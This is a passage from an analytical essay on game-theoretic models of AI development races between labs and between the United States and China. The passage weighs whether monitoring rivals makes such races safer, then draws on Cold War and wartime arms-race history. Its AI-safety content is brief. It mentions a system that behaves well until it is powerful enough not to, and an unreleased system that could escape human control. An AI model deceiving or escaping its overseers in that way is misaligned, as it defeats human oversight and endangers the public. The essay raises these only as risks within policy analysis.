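But being watched can also give a leader a reason to slow down. Bostrom imagines a country that can keep at most about one generation of weapons secret from its enemy. Developing new generations faster wouldn't lengthen its lead and would only give both countries more destructive weapons sooner. It would do best to advance as slowly as it could while keeping an acceptable lead. This argument concerns leaks that let the rival copy the technology, so it applies to theft more than to monitoring, but it does show that a loss of secrecy needn't push both sides to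 go faster.

### One winner and one prize

The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) offers its practical advice on the condition that "these results persist in more realistic models". The finding that competition leads to underinvestment in safety has persisted, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a familiar mechanism. The claim that knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous depends much more on the details of the model.

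One such detail is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. When they let luck affect the outcome, public information became safer than private information unless a small lead nearly guaranteed a win.

The model also assumes that the winner takes the whole prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) changes this by having every team promise to give part of its winnings to good causes. In the model, the promise acts like a reduction in enmity, because a team loses less if its rival wins. If η is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, its safety level is 0.3. That level rises to 0.54 if both teams have pledged half the prize to causes they value 80 percent as much as winning. The paper also found that firms rarely wanted to withdraw from the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, and that this knowledge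 often gave firms that had not yet signed up more reason to join. States might find it harder to promise away a military advantage than companies would to promise away profits.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) changes both assumptions. Its two countries can't be sure who will win, and the size of the winner's advantage can vary. Under some conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence serves each country's self-interest better than a race.

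Dropping the assumption that only the winner's system affects safety can also raise the predicted risk. The loser of an AI race would probably build its system too, or would already have tested dangerous versions of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count toward overall safety and found that both sides then took less care, since each bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit. In the no-information case with η = 1, a team that would have chosen a safety level of 0.5 chooses 0.25 if the two sides' precautions count equally. Because the risk rises whatever the teams know, this result strengthens the case against races but not the case against monitoring in particular.

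### A single choice

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others, and can't change it later. It therefore can't decide to slow down after seeing a rival do so. A team can use what it knows about a rival only to work out how much risk it needs to take to win.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leader gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk disaster, and the risk can grow with the gap. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. When pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

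Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system. The longer it stays hidden, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it is to stop holding back. So in this model hidden capabilities make restraint harder, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found when enmity between rivals was high. Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

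Accounting for time can also change the effect of a large gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. A moderately hostile state that is behind holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a larger gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the findings. A bitter rival might therefore be more dangerous if it learned it was far behind than if it thought it was close.

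*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a relevant experiment in which pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

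The two main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's behavior was consistent across the statistical models. The effect of being behind was weaker, and was statistically significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not the other (p = 0.113).

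These players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone. Players in every group could also see their opponent's progress, so we can't tell whether hiding it would have made them more careful. The results do suggest that people respond to a rival's behavior as well as its progress. If so, news that a rival is being careful might influence people as much as news that it is close.

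### The price of safety

In the model, every precaution reduces speed, and each point of safety lowers the score by one point. Many later models share the premise that safety reduces speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this loss of speed an "alignment tax" and concludes that competitors may race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also derives a race to the bottom, but only if safety work slows the growth of capability.

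The condition doesn't always hold. In *AI arms race*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, one comment on the paper argues that developers need at least some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. A company that sells an AI agent, for example, loses customers if the agent deletes their files. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers who skip precautions may be found out. If they are, nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing. But concern for customers and reputation mostly encourages the kinds of safety that people can observe before a disaster, so it provides less protection against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to.

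Safety techniques that slowed teams less would make the race less dangerous, but they wouldn't remove the model's case against monitoring unless they slowed teams so little that nobody had a reason to skip them. Halving the speed lost to precautions has the same effect as doubling μ. In the table, moving from μ = 2 to μ = 4 lowers the risk in both the private and public cases, but the gap between them grows from 0.08 to 0.15, because the change helps more when teams can't see how close the race is.

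### Accurate information

In the model's public-information case, every team knows its rivals' capabilities exactly. Real-world estimates of China's lag have ranged from four to nine months, and they exclude anything companies don't disclose.

Under the formula for the leader's safety, a leader's mistake about the size of its lead can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If η is 0.5 and the true lead is 0.4, a well-informed leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 percent risk. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk. But a leader that is 0.1 ahead and thinks it is 0.5 ahead takes full precautions. A follower that knows the truth can then overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.9, and the risk is about 10 percent, compared with 80 percent if both had known the truth. The mistaken leader loses the race, but its expected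 payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.45, because a rival's success is worth half as much to it as its own and is now very likely.

The private-information case is also unrealistic, though less obviously. Its teams don't know how capable their rival is, but they know the correct odds, so their guesses are neither too high nor too low on average. The model therefore compares exact knowledge with unbiased uncertainty, whereas those who favor monitoring usually mean to compare a reasonable estimate with an alarmed guess. The Armstrong model doesn't rule out the possibility, noted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that a state that overestimates its rival will invest too much in capability and run more risk than it would with complete information.

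The model also takes what the teams know as given, whereas governments can choose what to reveal. They may hide their progress to avoid provoking a rival or exaggerate it to discourage one. A state that learns something about its rival therefore has to consider whether the rival wanted it to.

### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more when enmity and μ are both low, and keep their knowledge secret when either is high. But they warn in a footnote that even then, secrecy can interfere with building trust and make it hard for teams to reach an agreement. They also recommend lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging rival projects. They add that such coordination might let teams agree to leave the Nash equilibrium.

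The footnote matters because the model holds enmity fixed while it varies what the teams know. If openness also reduces enmity, it raises risk in one way and lowers it in another. For two teams with μ = 2 and η = 1, the risk is 0.33 under secrecy about rivals and 0.42 under openness. If openness also cut enmity by about a quarter, to 0.76, the risk would return to 0.33. If it cut enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall to 0.23.

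Whether openness would achieve that depends on how each side gets the information. A government that voluntarily discloses its progress may gain some trust, but one that learns a rival has obtained its secrets is unlikely to feel friendlier, so unilateral monitoring could bring the extra risk without the offsetting benefit. Secrecy also has harms that the model leaves out. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks of continuing.

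## When better information makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins and that each team sets its precautions once. Information about a rival can make a race safer in two models that each drop one of these assumptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the contest, and Fudenberg and Koh let rivals watch each other and change course.

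### How surely a lead wins

A weaker team sometimes has the right idea first. To allow for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues keep Armstrong's race between two competitors but turn the result into a matter of probability. Each state still has a score k = x − s, its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k1) / (exp(m·k1) + exp(m·k2)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, each state has a half chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the race approaches Armstrong's version, in which the state with the higher score is certain to win.

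| Lead in score | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.48 | 72% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 88% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The lead of 0.48 is the average gap in capability between two states in the paper's main illustration, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity (η) is 0.9. The lead of 1 is what a state gains by taking no precautions when an equally capable rival takes every precaution.

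More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. If neither state in the illustration knows even its own capability, the risk of disaster is zero at m = 2, about 5 percent at m = 6, and 20 percent when the higher score always wins.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the same change to a race between three companies. It starts from a scenario in which the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a head start counted for half as much, they would take 29 months and the risk would fall to 49 percent. If it counted for twice as much, the risk would rise to 81 percent. The paper sets the decisiveness of the contest at the value that makes the companies race at the assumed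 speed, rather than measuring it, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much decisiveness could matter.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Suppose two states can see that their capabilities are equal. The trade-off is the same as in Armstrong's model, except that lowering safety by a small amount ε now raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. The gain is therefore mεsη/4, and the cost is ε/2. The two balance when

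s = 2/(mη), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With η = 0.9, the two states take full precautions at m = 2. At m = 6 they choose a safety level of 0.37, which means a 63 percent risk of disaster. When the higher score always wins, they choose 0 and disaster is certain.

If one state is ahead by 0.8 and m = 6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.86 and the follower chooses 0.29. The follower wins one time in five, so the overall risk is about 25 percent, compared with 11 percent without luck. Although luck makes a close race safer, it makes a lopsided one more dangerous because a reckless follower occasionally wins.

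In this model, disclosure leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety to win if they discover they are close. When the gap is wide and enmity is high, the leader does nearly all of the relaxing, while the follower stays reckless but seldom gets to build anything.

Which effect is larger, averaged over all the capabilities the states might have, depends on decisiveness (m). In the main illustration, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and less dangerous when m is below that. As luck matters more, the temptation to cut safety falls fastest for rivals who can see that they are level, because a small cut matters most to them. It falls more slowly for a weak state that is gambling because it can't see its rival's capability.

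An m of 6 is already fairly decisive, since the stronger of two equally careful states with an average gap between them would win 95 percent of the time. So in this illustration, openness does more harm than good only when a typical lead almost decides the race. The added risk from openness also fades at the other extreme, where the higher score always wins and both kinds of information give a risk of about 49.5 percent.

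That near-tie depends on the values chosen. With no luck, and with μ (the top of the range of capabilities) at 1 + η or more, Armstrong's formulas make public information the more dangerous case when

μ > ((1 + η)² + η²) / (3η).

The published article prints a cube where the formula here has its first square, which appears to be a mistake. With μ = 2 and η = 0.5, the formulas here give a risk of 23 percent with public information and 19 percent with private information, whereas the printed version would make public information safer.

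All these figures assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is equally dangerous, the two evenly matched rivals at m = 6 lower their safety level from 0.37 to 0.20, and the risk rises from 63 to 80 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that strong states, which would otherwise be careful, become much more willing to cut corners on safety when the danger is shared. They also find that if a race is highly decisive or both systems are equally dangerous, it can become about as dangerous as possible even when enmity is low.

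### Racing and pacing

In Emery-Xu's model, a state can respond to what it knows about a rival's strength but not to what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two developers can respond to both. Each developer's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed.

A developer's own progress raises its payoff at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Compared with pacing, racing brings 1 − g of extra progress per unit of time. If both developers race, each gains only α − β from that progress, because the other's advance takes part of the benefit away. But if the rival will race anyway, a developer that also races gains the full α. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the hazard, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time while AI is ahead of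 safety:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, high enough that both developers would be better off pacing. Yet a developer with a slight lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.340, but would get 0.345 by racing too. This small difference is enough to keep both racing if each expects the other to.

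Faster safety research makes pacing easier because developers give up less speed. If safety research advanced at nine-tenths of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps, because a race gets more dangerous as it goes on and a patient developer gives more weight to that later danger.

Pacing can also come too late. Systems that are already ahead of safety research stay dangerous during a pause. If they are far enough ahead, waiting for safety research to catch up is not worthwhile, and both developers keep racing even though they would have paced from a safer starting point.

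### Progress that stays hidden

Hidden progress lets a developer build a lead before its rival can respond, and that lead grows with the lag between making progress and deploying it. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed and both developers are keeping pace with it, until one secretly starts racing at full speed. If the lag is two months, the racer makes two months' progress while its rival makes one, so it is a month ahead when the rival finds out. If the lag is eight months, it is four months ahead. The rival then races too, but the gap never closes because both are moving at full speed.

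Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the same values as before (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), a discount rate of 3, a constant hazard and time measured in years, pacing survives a lag of about one month if the hazard is 0.6, three months if it is 0.75, and seven months if it is 0.9. Pacing fails however short the lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and survives any lag if it is 1 or above. The exact number of months means little, because a discount rate of 3 means developers value next year's payoff at a twentieth of today's. But the pattern is general. Shortening the lag matters only at intermediate levels of danger, where developers would pace if they could be sure of catching a cheat in time.

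Even perfect information wouldn't guarantee restraint, because racing and pacing can both be equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh still think developers could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside their labs.

The model probably understates the problem of secrecy in one respect. In the model, a hidden system brings no benefit and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. A real lab could use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, and the system could escape or cause an accident before any outsider knew it existed.

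### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask how quickly each firm would need to learn that the other had stopped.

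In this model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger lasts as long as either firm is advancing, and it is high enough that each would like to stop if the other did too. If each firm could immediately see the other stop, both would stop, because each would know that the other would follow.

Delay makes it costly to go first. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival, which hasn't yet noticed, keeps advancing and keeps the danger alive. If news travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a race that never ends is certain to end in disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, this happens when the average delay exceeds

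(λ − α + β) / (rα),

where λ is the hazard and r is the discount rate. Their sample values are λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, which give a delay of 15. Since the hazard is 1, the average time until a race ends in disaster is also 1. So news could take fifteen times as long as the expected time to disaster, and each firm would still find it worthwhile to stop. A safe stop by both firms is worth 10 in this example and racing forever is worth about 1.2, so even a 5 percent chance that the news arrives in time is enough.

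Firms may still go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information, because each would rather stop second. How far they overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

### Trust

Slow news is tolerable only if each firm is certain that its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Such a rival could be rational but believe that the danger is much smaller than others think.

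There are now two ways for firms to stop. They can stop together at a known time, each hoping that the other does the same, or one can stop first and hope that the other sees it and follows. Each requires some minimum level of trust, meaning the probability that the rival is willing to stop. For the same sample values, the minimums are:

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
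|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |

Faster news makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because its rival responds sooner, but harder for both to stop together, because each is more tempted to keep going briefly and check whether the other has stopped. If trust is below both figures in a row of the table, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

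Better monitoring can therefore make a race more dangerous before it makes it safer. Two firms with 10 percent trust in each other can stop together when the average delay is 2, but they can't stop at all when it is 1, and one of them will stop first when it is 0.5. The trust needed is low in all three cases because a safe stop is worth so much in this example. With more trust, the problem mostly disappears. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other would stop, and the average delay is 2, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

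These results assume that stopping is permanent, but a lab that pauses can start again. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of resuming could prolong a race or help to end it sooner. They also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. A severe but steady danger of this kind cannot end the race, because stopping would not remove it. Firms already facing a high risk would have less to lose by continuing.

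### Companies and countries

Applying either set of models to the United States and China means treating each country as one competitor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) acknowledges that American companies, not the government, currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. But it cites military awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Chinese military researchers who saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of wider American strength. Beijing may therefore respond to American companies' progress as if it were the government's, even if Washington doesn't control it.

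The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about their own profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would find pacing more attractive than they do, but a government may also fear a rival's lead more than a company does.

### A small gap and high enmity

The average results in Emery-Xu's model cover every pair of states, including pairs that are far apart in capability. Washington and Beijing already know that they are fairly close, so better information is less likely to reveal a gap large enough to let the leader relax.

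Strong, close rivals can be worse off with public information even at the point where it makes no difference on average. In a race with m = 6 and η = 0.9, for example, two states might each have a capability of 1.2 out of a possible 1.44. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, each chooses a safety level of about 0.7 if it knows only its own capability, because a strong state expects to win and so can be careful. If the two can see that they are level, each chooses 0.37. In a less decisive race, with m below about 2.2, level rivals take full precautions even though they can see each other.

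If Washington learned that American labs' unreleased models were much further ahead of China's than published estimates suggest, it could take more care without expecting to lose the race.

Lower enmity would help more reliably than either secrecy or openness. If enmity (η) fell from 0.9 to 0.5, two evenly matched rivals at m = 6 would raise their safety level from 0.37 to 0.67, nearly halving the risk. Enmity between the two governments depends partly on what each thinks the other would do with superintelligence, which no test of a model can reveal.

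Emery-Xu and colleagues add that if one side is less concerned about a disaster, the other side also takes less care. They suggest that autocracies may be less concerned, since democracies make more effort to limit their own military casualties. That is thin evidence about China and AI, and a ruling party has as much to lose as anyone if an AI system escapes human control.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a more hostile relationship can make restraint easier. If a rival's progress does more damage (a higher β), a race in which both sides advance is worth less to each of them. This lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and lets firms tolerate slower news in *Racing to Ruin*. The result holds only if trust stays the same, and real hostility usually reduces trust. If each government is convinced that the other would never stop, every equilibrium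 is a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that either side is certain to race therefore also matters here.

A small lead also has mixed effects. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows to the speed of safety research while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. If safety advanced at half of full speed, an American lead of four to nine months would disappear in eight to 18 months. Until then, Washington would have to watch China race and trust it to slow down once it caught up. A smaller lead would shorten the wait and leave Washington with less to give up. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models verified restraint between the two countries, finds that agreements are harder to sustain when the two sides are more alike. If they are equally capable, an agreement holds only if a country that broke it would need a fairly long lead to win decisively.

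### How decisive is AI?

Nobody knows how decisive the race to superintelligence is. The strongest reason to think it very decisive is that an intelligence explosion is possible, while the strongest reason for doubt is that Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones for years despite having far fewer advanced chips. The decisiveness value that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses for competing labs would give a country four to nine months ahead of a single rival a 57 to 66 percent chance of winning, and an intelligence explosion would raise that chance sharply.

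Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how fast and how certain people expect progress to be. A race to improve a familiar technology is more decisive than a search for an unknown one. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many researchers now expect it within a decade, so by this test decisiveness has probably risen. Decisiveness may still be low for superintelligence if building it requires ideas nobody has had yet.

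Governments act on how decisive they believe a race is, even if they are wrong. A state might even cut safety in a race it considers indecisive if it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. Decisiveness is also easy to confuse with the size of the prize. A small lead could settle who builds superintelligence first without letting the winner dominate the loser. In that case, m would be high but η fairly low, and evenly matched rivals would take more care than if η were also high.

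The same dispute affects Fudenberg and Koh's models in another way. A government that expects each step forward to bring a large advantage has a high α, so the danger must be greater before it will pace.

### Knowing where a rival is and what it is doing

The hazard is just as uncertain, and it determines whether monitoring could help the two countries pace. If both governments think the danger is low, they will race however well they can see each other. If both think it is very high, they could pace even with slow and patchy information. Monitoring matters most if they think the danger is in between. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both sides agree on the hazard, but Washington and Beijing may not. A government that sees its rival hurrying can't easily tell whether the rival is hostile or just less worried.

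The race models also assume that both sides learn about each other equally fast, but American labs can hide progress more easily than Chinese ones because they keep most of their leading AI systems closed. If developing AI safely meant going at half speed, an American lab that secretly raced at full speed for eight months would add four months to the existing American lead. Beijing has reason to consider that possibility before agreeing to slow down, even if no American lab is secretly racing.

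The two sets of models also concern different kinds of information. In Emery-Xu's model, the race becomes more dangerous when close rivals learn each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's, restraint becomes easier when each side quickly learns whether the other has sped up or stopped. Tests of released AI models mostly provide the first kind. Washington can use them to learn how capable a Chinese lab was when it finished the model, but not whether the lab has since paused or begun a larger training run. A satellite image of a busy data center doesn't settle the question either, since the chips could be serving customers. So the United States and China currently have a fair amount of information that could make their race more dangerous, but rather little that could help them slow it down.

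## What past arms races show about intelligence and speed

Models of AI races depend on assumptions about how a state reacts to news about its rival, and records from the Second World War and the Cold War show how some governments did react. The best-known cases are the fear of a German atomic bomb, the supposed Soviet lead in missiles, the launch of Sputnik, Soviet spying on the American bomb, and two Soviet searches for American threats that did not exist. Governments usually sped up after bad news about a rival and seldom slowed much after good news.

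### The German atomic bomb

Refugee scientists who feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb pushed the American and British governments to start work on one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American one was due. He had no intelligence about the German program. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew, and he wanted more support for his own work. That summer the American project moved from research to production. At about the same time, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be worth pursuing during the war.

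American alarm about a German bomb owed more to American progress than to anything Germany had done. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when they would have a weapon, and they inferred that Germany could build one too. In terms of Armstrong's model, the Americans had learned about their own capability and guessed their rival's.

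The Germans, by contrast, underestimated their rival. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) reports that the German physicists whom Britain interned after the war thought they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. Better intelligence might have led them to press for a larger program, though Germany could hardly have afforded one.

The Americans were slow to be reassured about Germany's atomic bomb program. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists discovered in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not accept the information they passed on. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed with the British that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he would not treat this as final while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. The Alsos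 mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, then followed Allied troops into Europe and searched German laboratories. By November 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

The work went on at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, was the only scientist to leave the project because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that most of the colleagues who shared his concerns stayed because they were curious about the science. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, made Rotblat keep his reason for leaving secret, so his departure could not start a debate.

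Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Earlier intelligence might have kept scientists like him from promoting the project in 1939, but by 1944 the project no longer depended on them, and its leaders had found other uses for the weapon. In March 1944, eight months before Goudsmit found that Germany had no bomb, Rotblat heard Groves say that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

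### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. American intelligence agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that the agencies moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In December the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ones became operational, and 500 after two or three years. These were estimates of what Soviet factories could make if they tried, since nobody had seen the missiles.

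Public predictions were more alarming. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article in the CIA's files, repeats the columnist Joseph Alsop's prediction that in 1961 the United States would have 70 ICBMs and the Soviet Union 1,000. Soviet leaders encouraged such fears, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

The secret estimates came down over the next few years, as declassified documents show.

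| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | All agencies | 35 in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 in mid-1961, 200 in mid-1963 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 in mid-1961, 400 in mid-1963 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 in mid-1961, 700 in mid-1963 |
| June 1961 | CIA | 50–100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 at the time, 75–125 in mid-1963 |
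| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 in mid-1961, 250 in mid-1963 |

The agencies disagreed so widely in August 1960 because they had almost no direct evidence. They could not identify any operational launch sites apart from the test range, so they reasoned from Soviet strategy and the way Soviet factories usually worked. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces the agencies' August 1960 conclusions, and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives their figures for mid-1961.

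Some analysts had already come close to the truth. According to a declassified Department of Defense history, a working group reported in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. In August the Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed negative evidence of this kind as insufficient.

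Photographs eventually settled the argument. The American satellite program Corona recovered its first film from orbit in August 1960, and further missions followed. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, by September 1961 analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. They cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four.

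The new evidence made some Soviet forces look smaller, but it confirmed that the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The forecast for mid-1963 also proved accurate. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* puts the number of operational ICBM launchers in October 1963 at 105 to 120.

The American buildup nevertheless continued. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, and its Minuteman force alone later leveled off at 1,000. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but in March Kennedy asked Congress to double Minuteman production capacity. The buildup therefore sped up before the September estimate, under an administration that already doubted the gap. By one often-repeated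 account, some advisers thought a few hundred missiles would be enough, and McNamara replied that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

Reassuring intelligence may still have limited the American buildup, since Air Force leaders had wanted at least twice as many Minutemen. But it was bad news for Moscow, whose weakness became public in October 1961, when an American official announced that the United States was far ahead. The Soviet Union kept building, and *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, an American estimate from 1972, counts 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that American analysts in the 1960s tended to underestimate future Soviet forces because they did not recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

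### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. American intelligence had warned in March that a Soviet satellite was possible within the year. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, President Eisenhower had nonetheless made the speed of the American satellite program a low priority. The secret warning did little to speed up the program, but the public launch sped it up considerably. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, describe a psychological shock that reshaped American priorities and scientific programs in the 1960s.

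An American launch attempt failed in December 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and voted money for science education. By the mid-1960s NASA was spending more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

Sputnik gave people accurate information, but they drew a false conclusion from it. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) explains that the satellite went up on the same type of rocket as the ICBM tested in August. The launch therefore proved that Soviet rockets were powerful, but not how many missiles the Soviet Union had. According to American Heritage, the United States was actually winning both the arms race and the early space race.

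Haste did kill people in these races. In October 1960 a Soviet commander rushed the first test of a new ICBM, which exploded on the launch pad and killed him and dozens of his men. In January 1967 a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test, when NASA was working to meet Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing by 1970. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, but it is a weaker example because it exploded in 1986, long after the race to the Moon was over.

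### Soviet atomic espionage

Soviet spies learned both how far the American bomb project had progressed and how to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed them detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet program by a year or two.

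That gain came from copying; learning that a rival was working on a bomb had a much weaker effect. Soviet agents reported British plans for a bomb in 1941, but Stalin approved only a small research project during the war and did not order a crash program until August 1945, after Hiroshima. The German invasion had left him few resources to spare, so secret reports might have influenced him more in peacetime. Still, a public demonstration again coincided with a change of pace that had not followed years of secret reports.

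American monitoring then had the same effect on the American program. In September 1949 an American aircraft over the Pacific picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test. Intelligence analysts had thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, although his scientific advisers had recommended against it. Such a bomb could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1953. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific was two and a half times as powerful as expected and scattered radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

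Of all these cases, the hydrogen bomb decision most closely matches the argument that monitoring is dangerous. The United States learned from accurate information that a bitter rival was closer than expected, and responded by developing a more dangerous weapon. Theft also played a part, because without it the Soviet Union would probably not have conducted the atomic test that American aircraft detected until 1950 or 1951.

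### The Soviet biological weapons program

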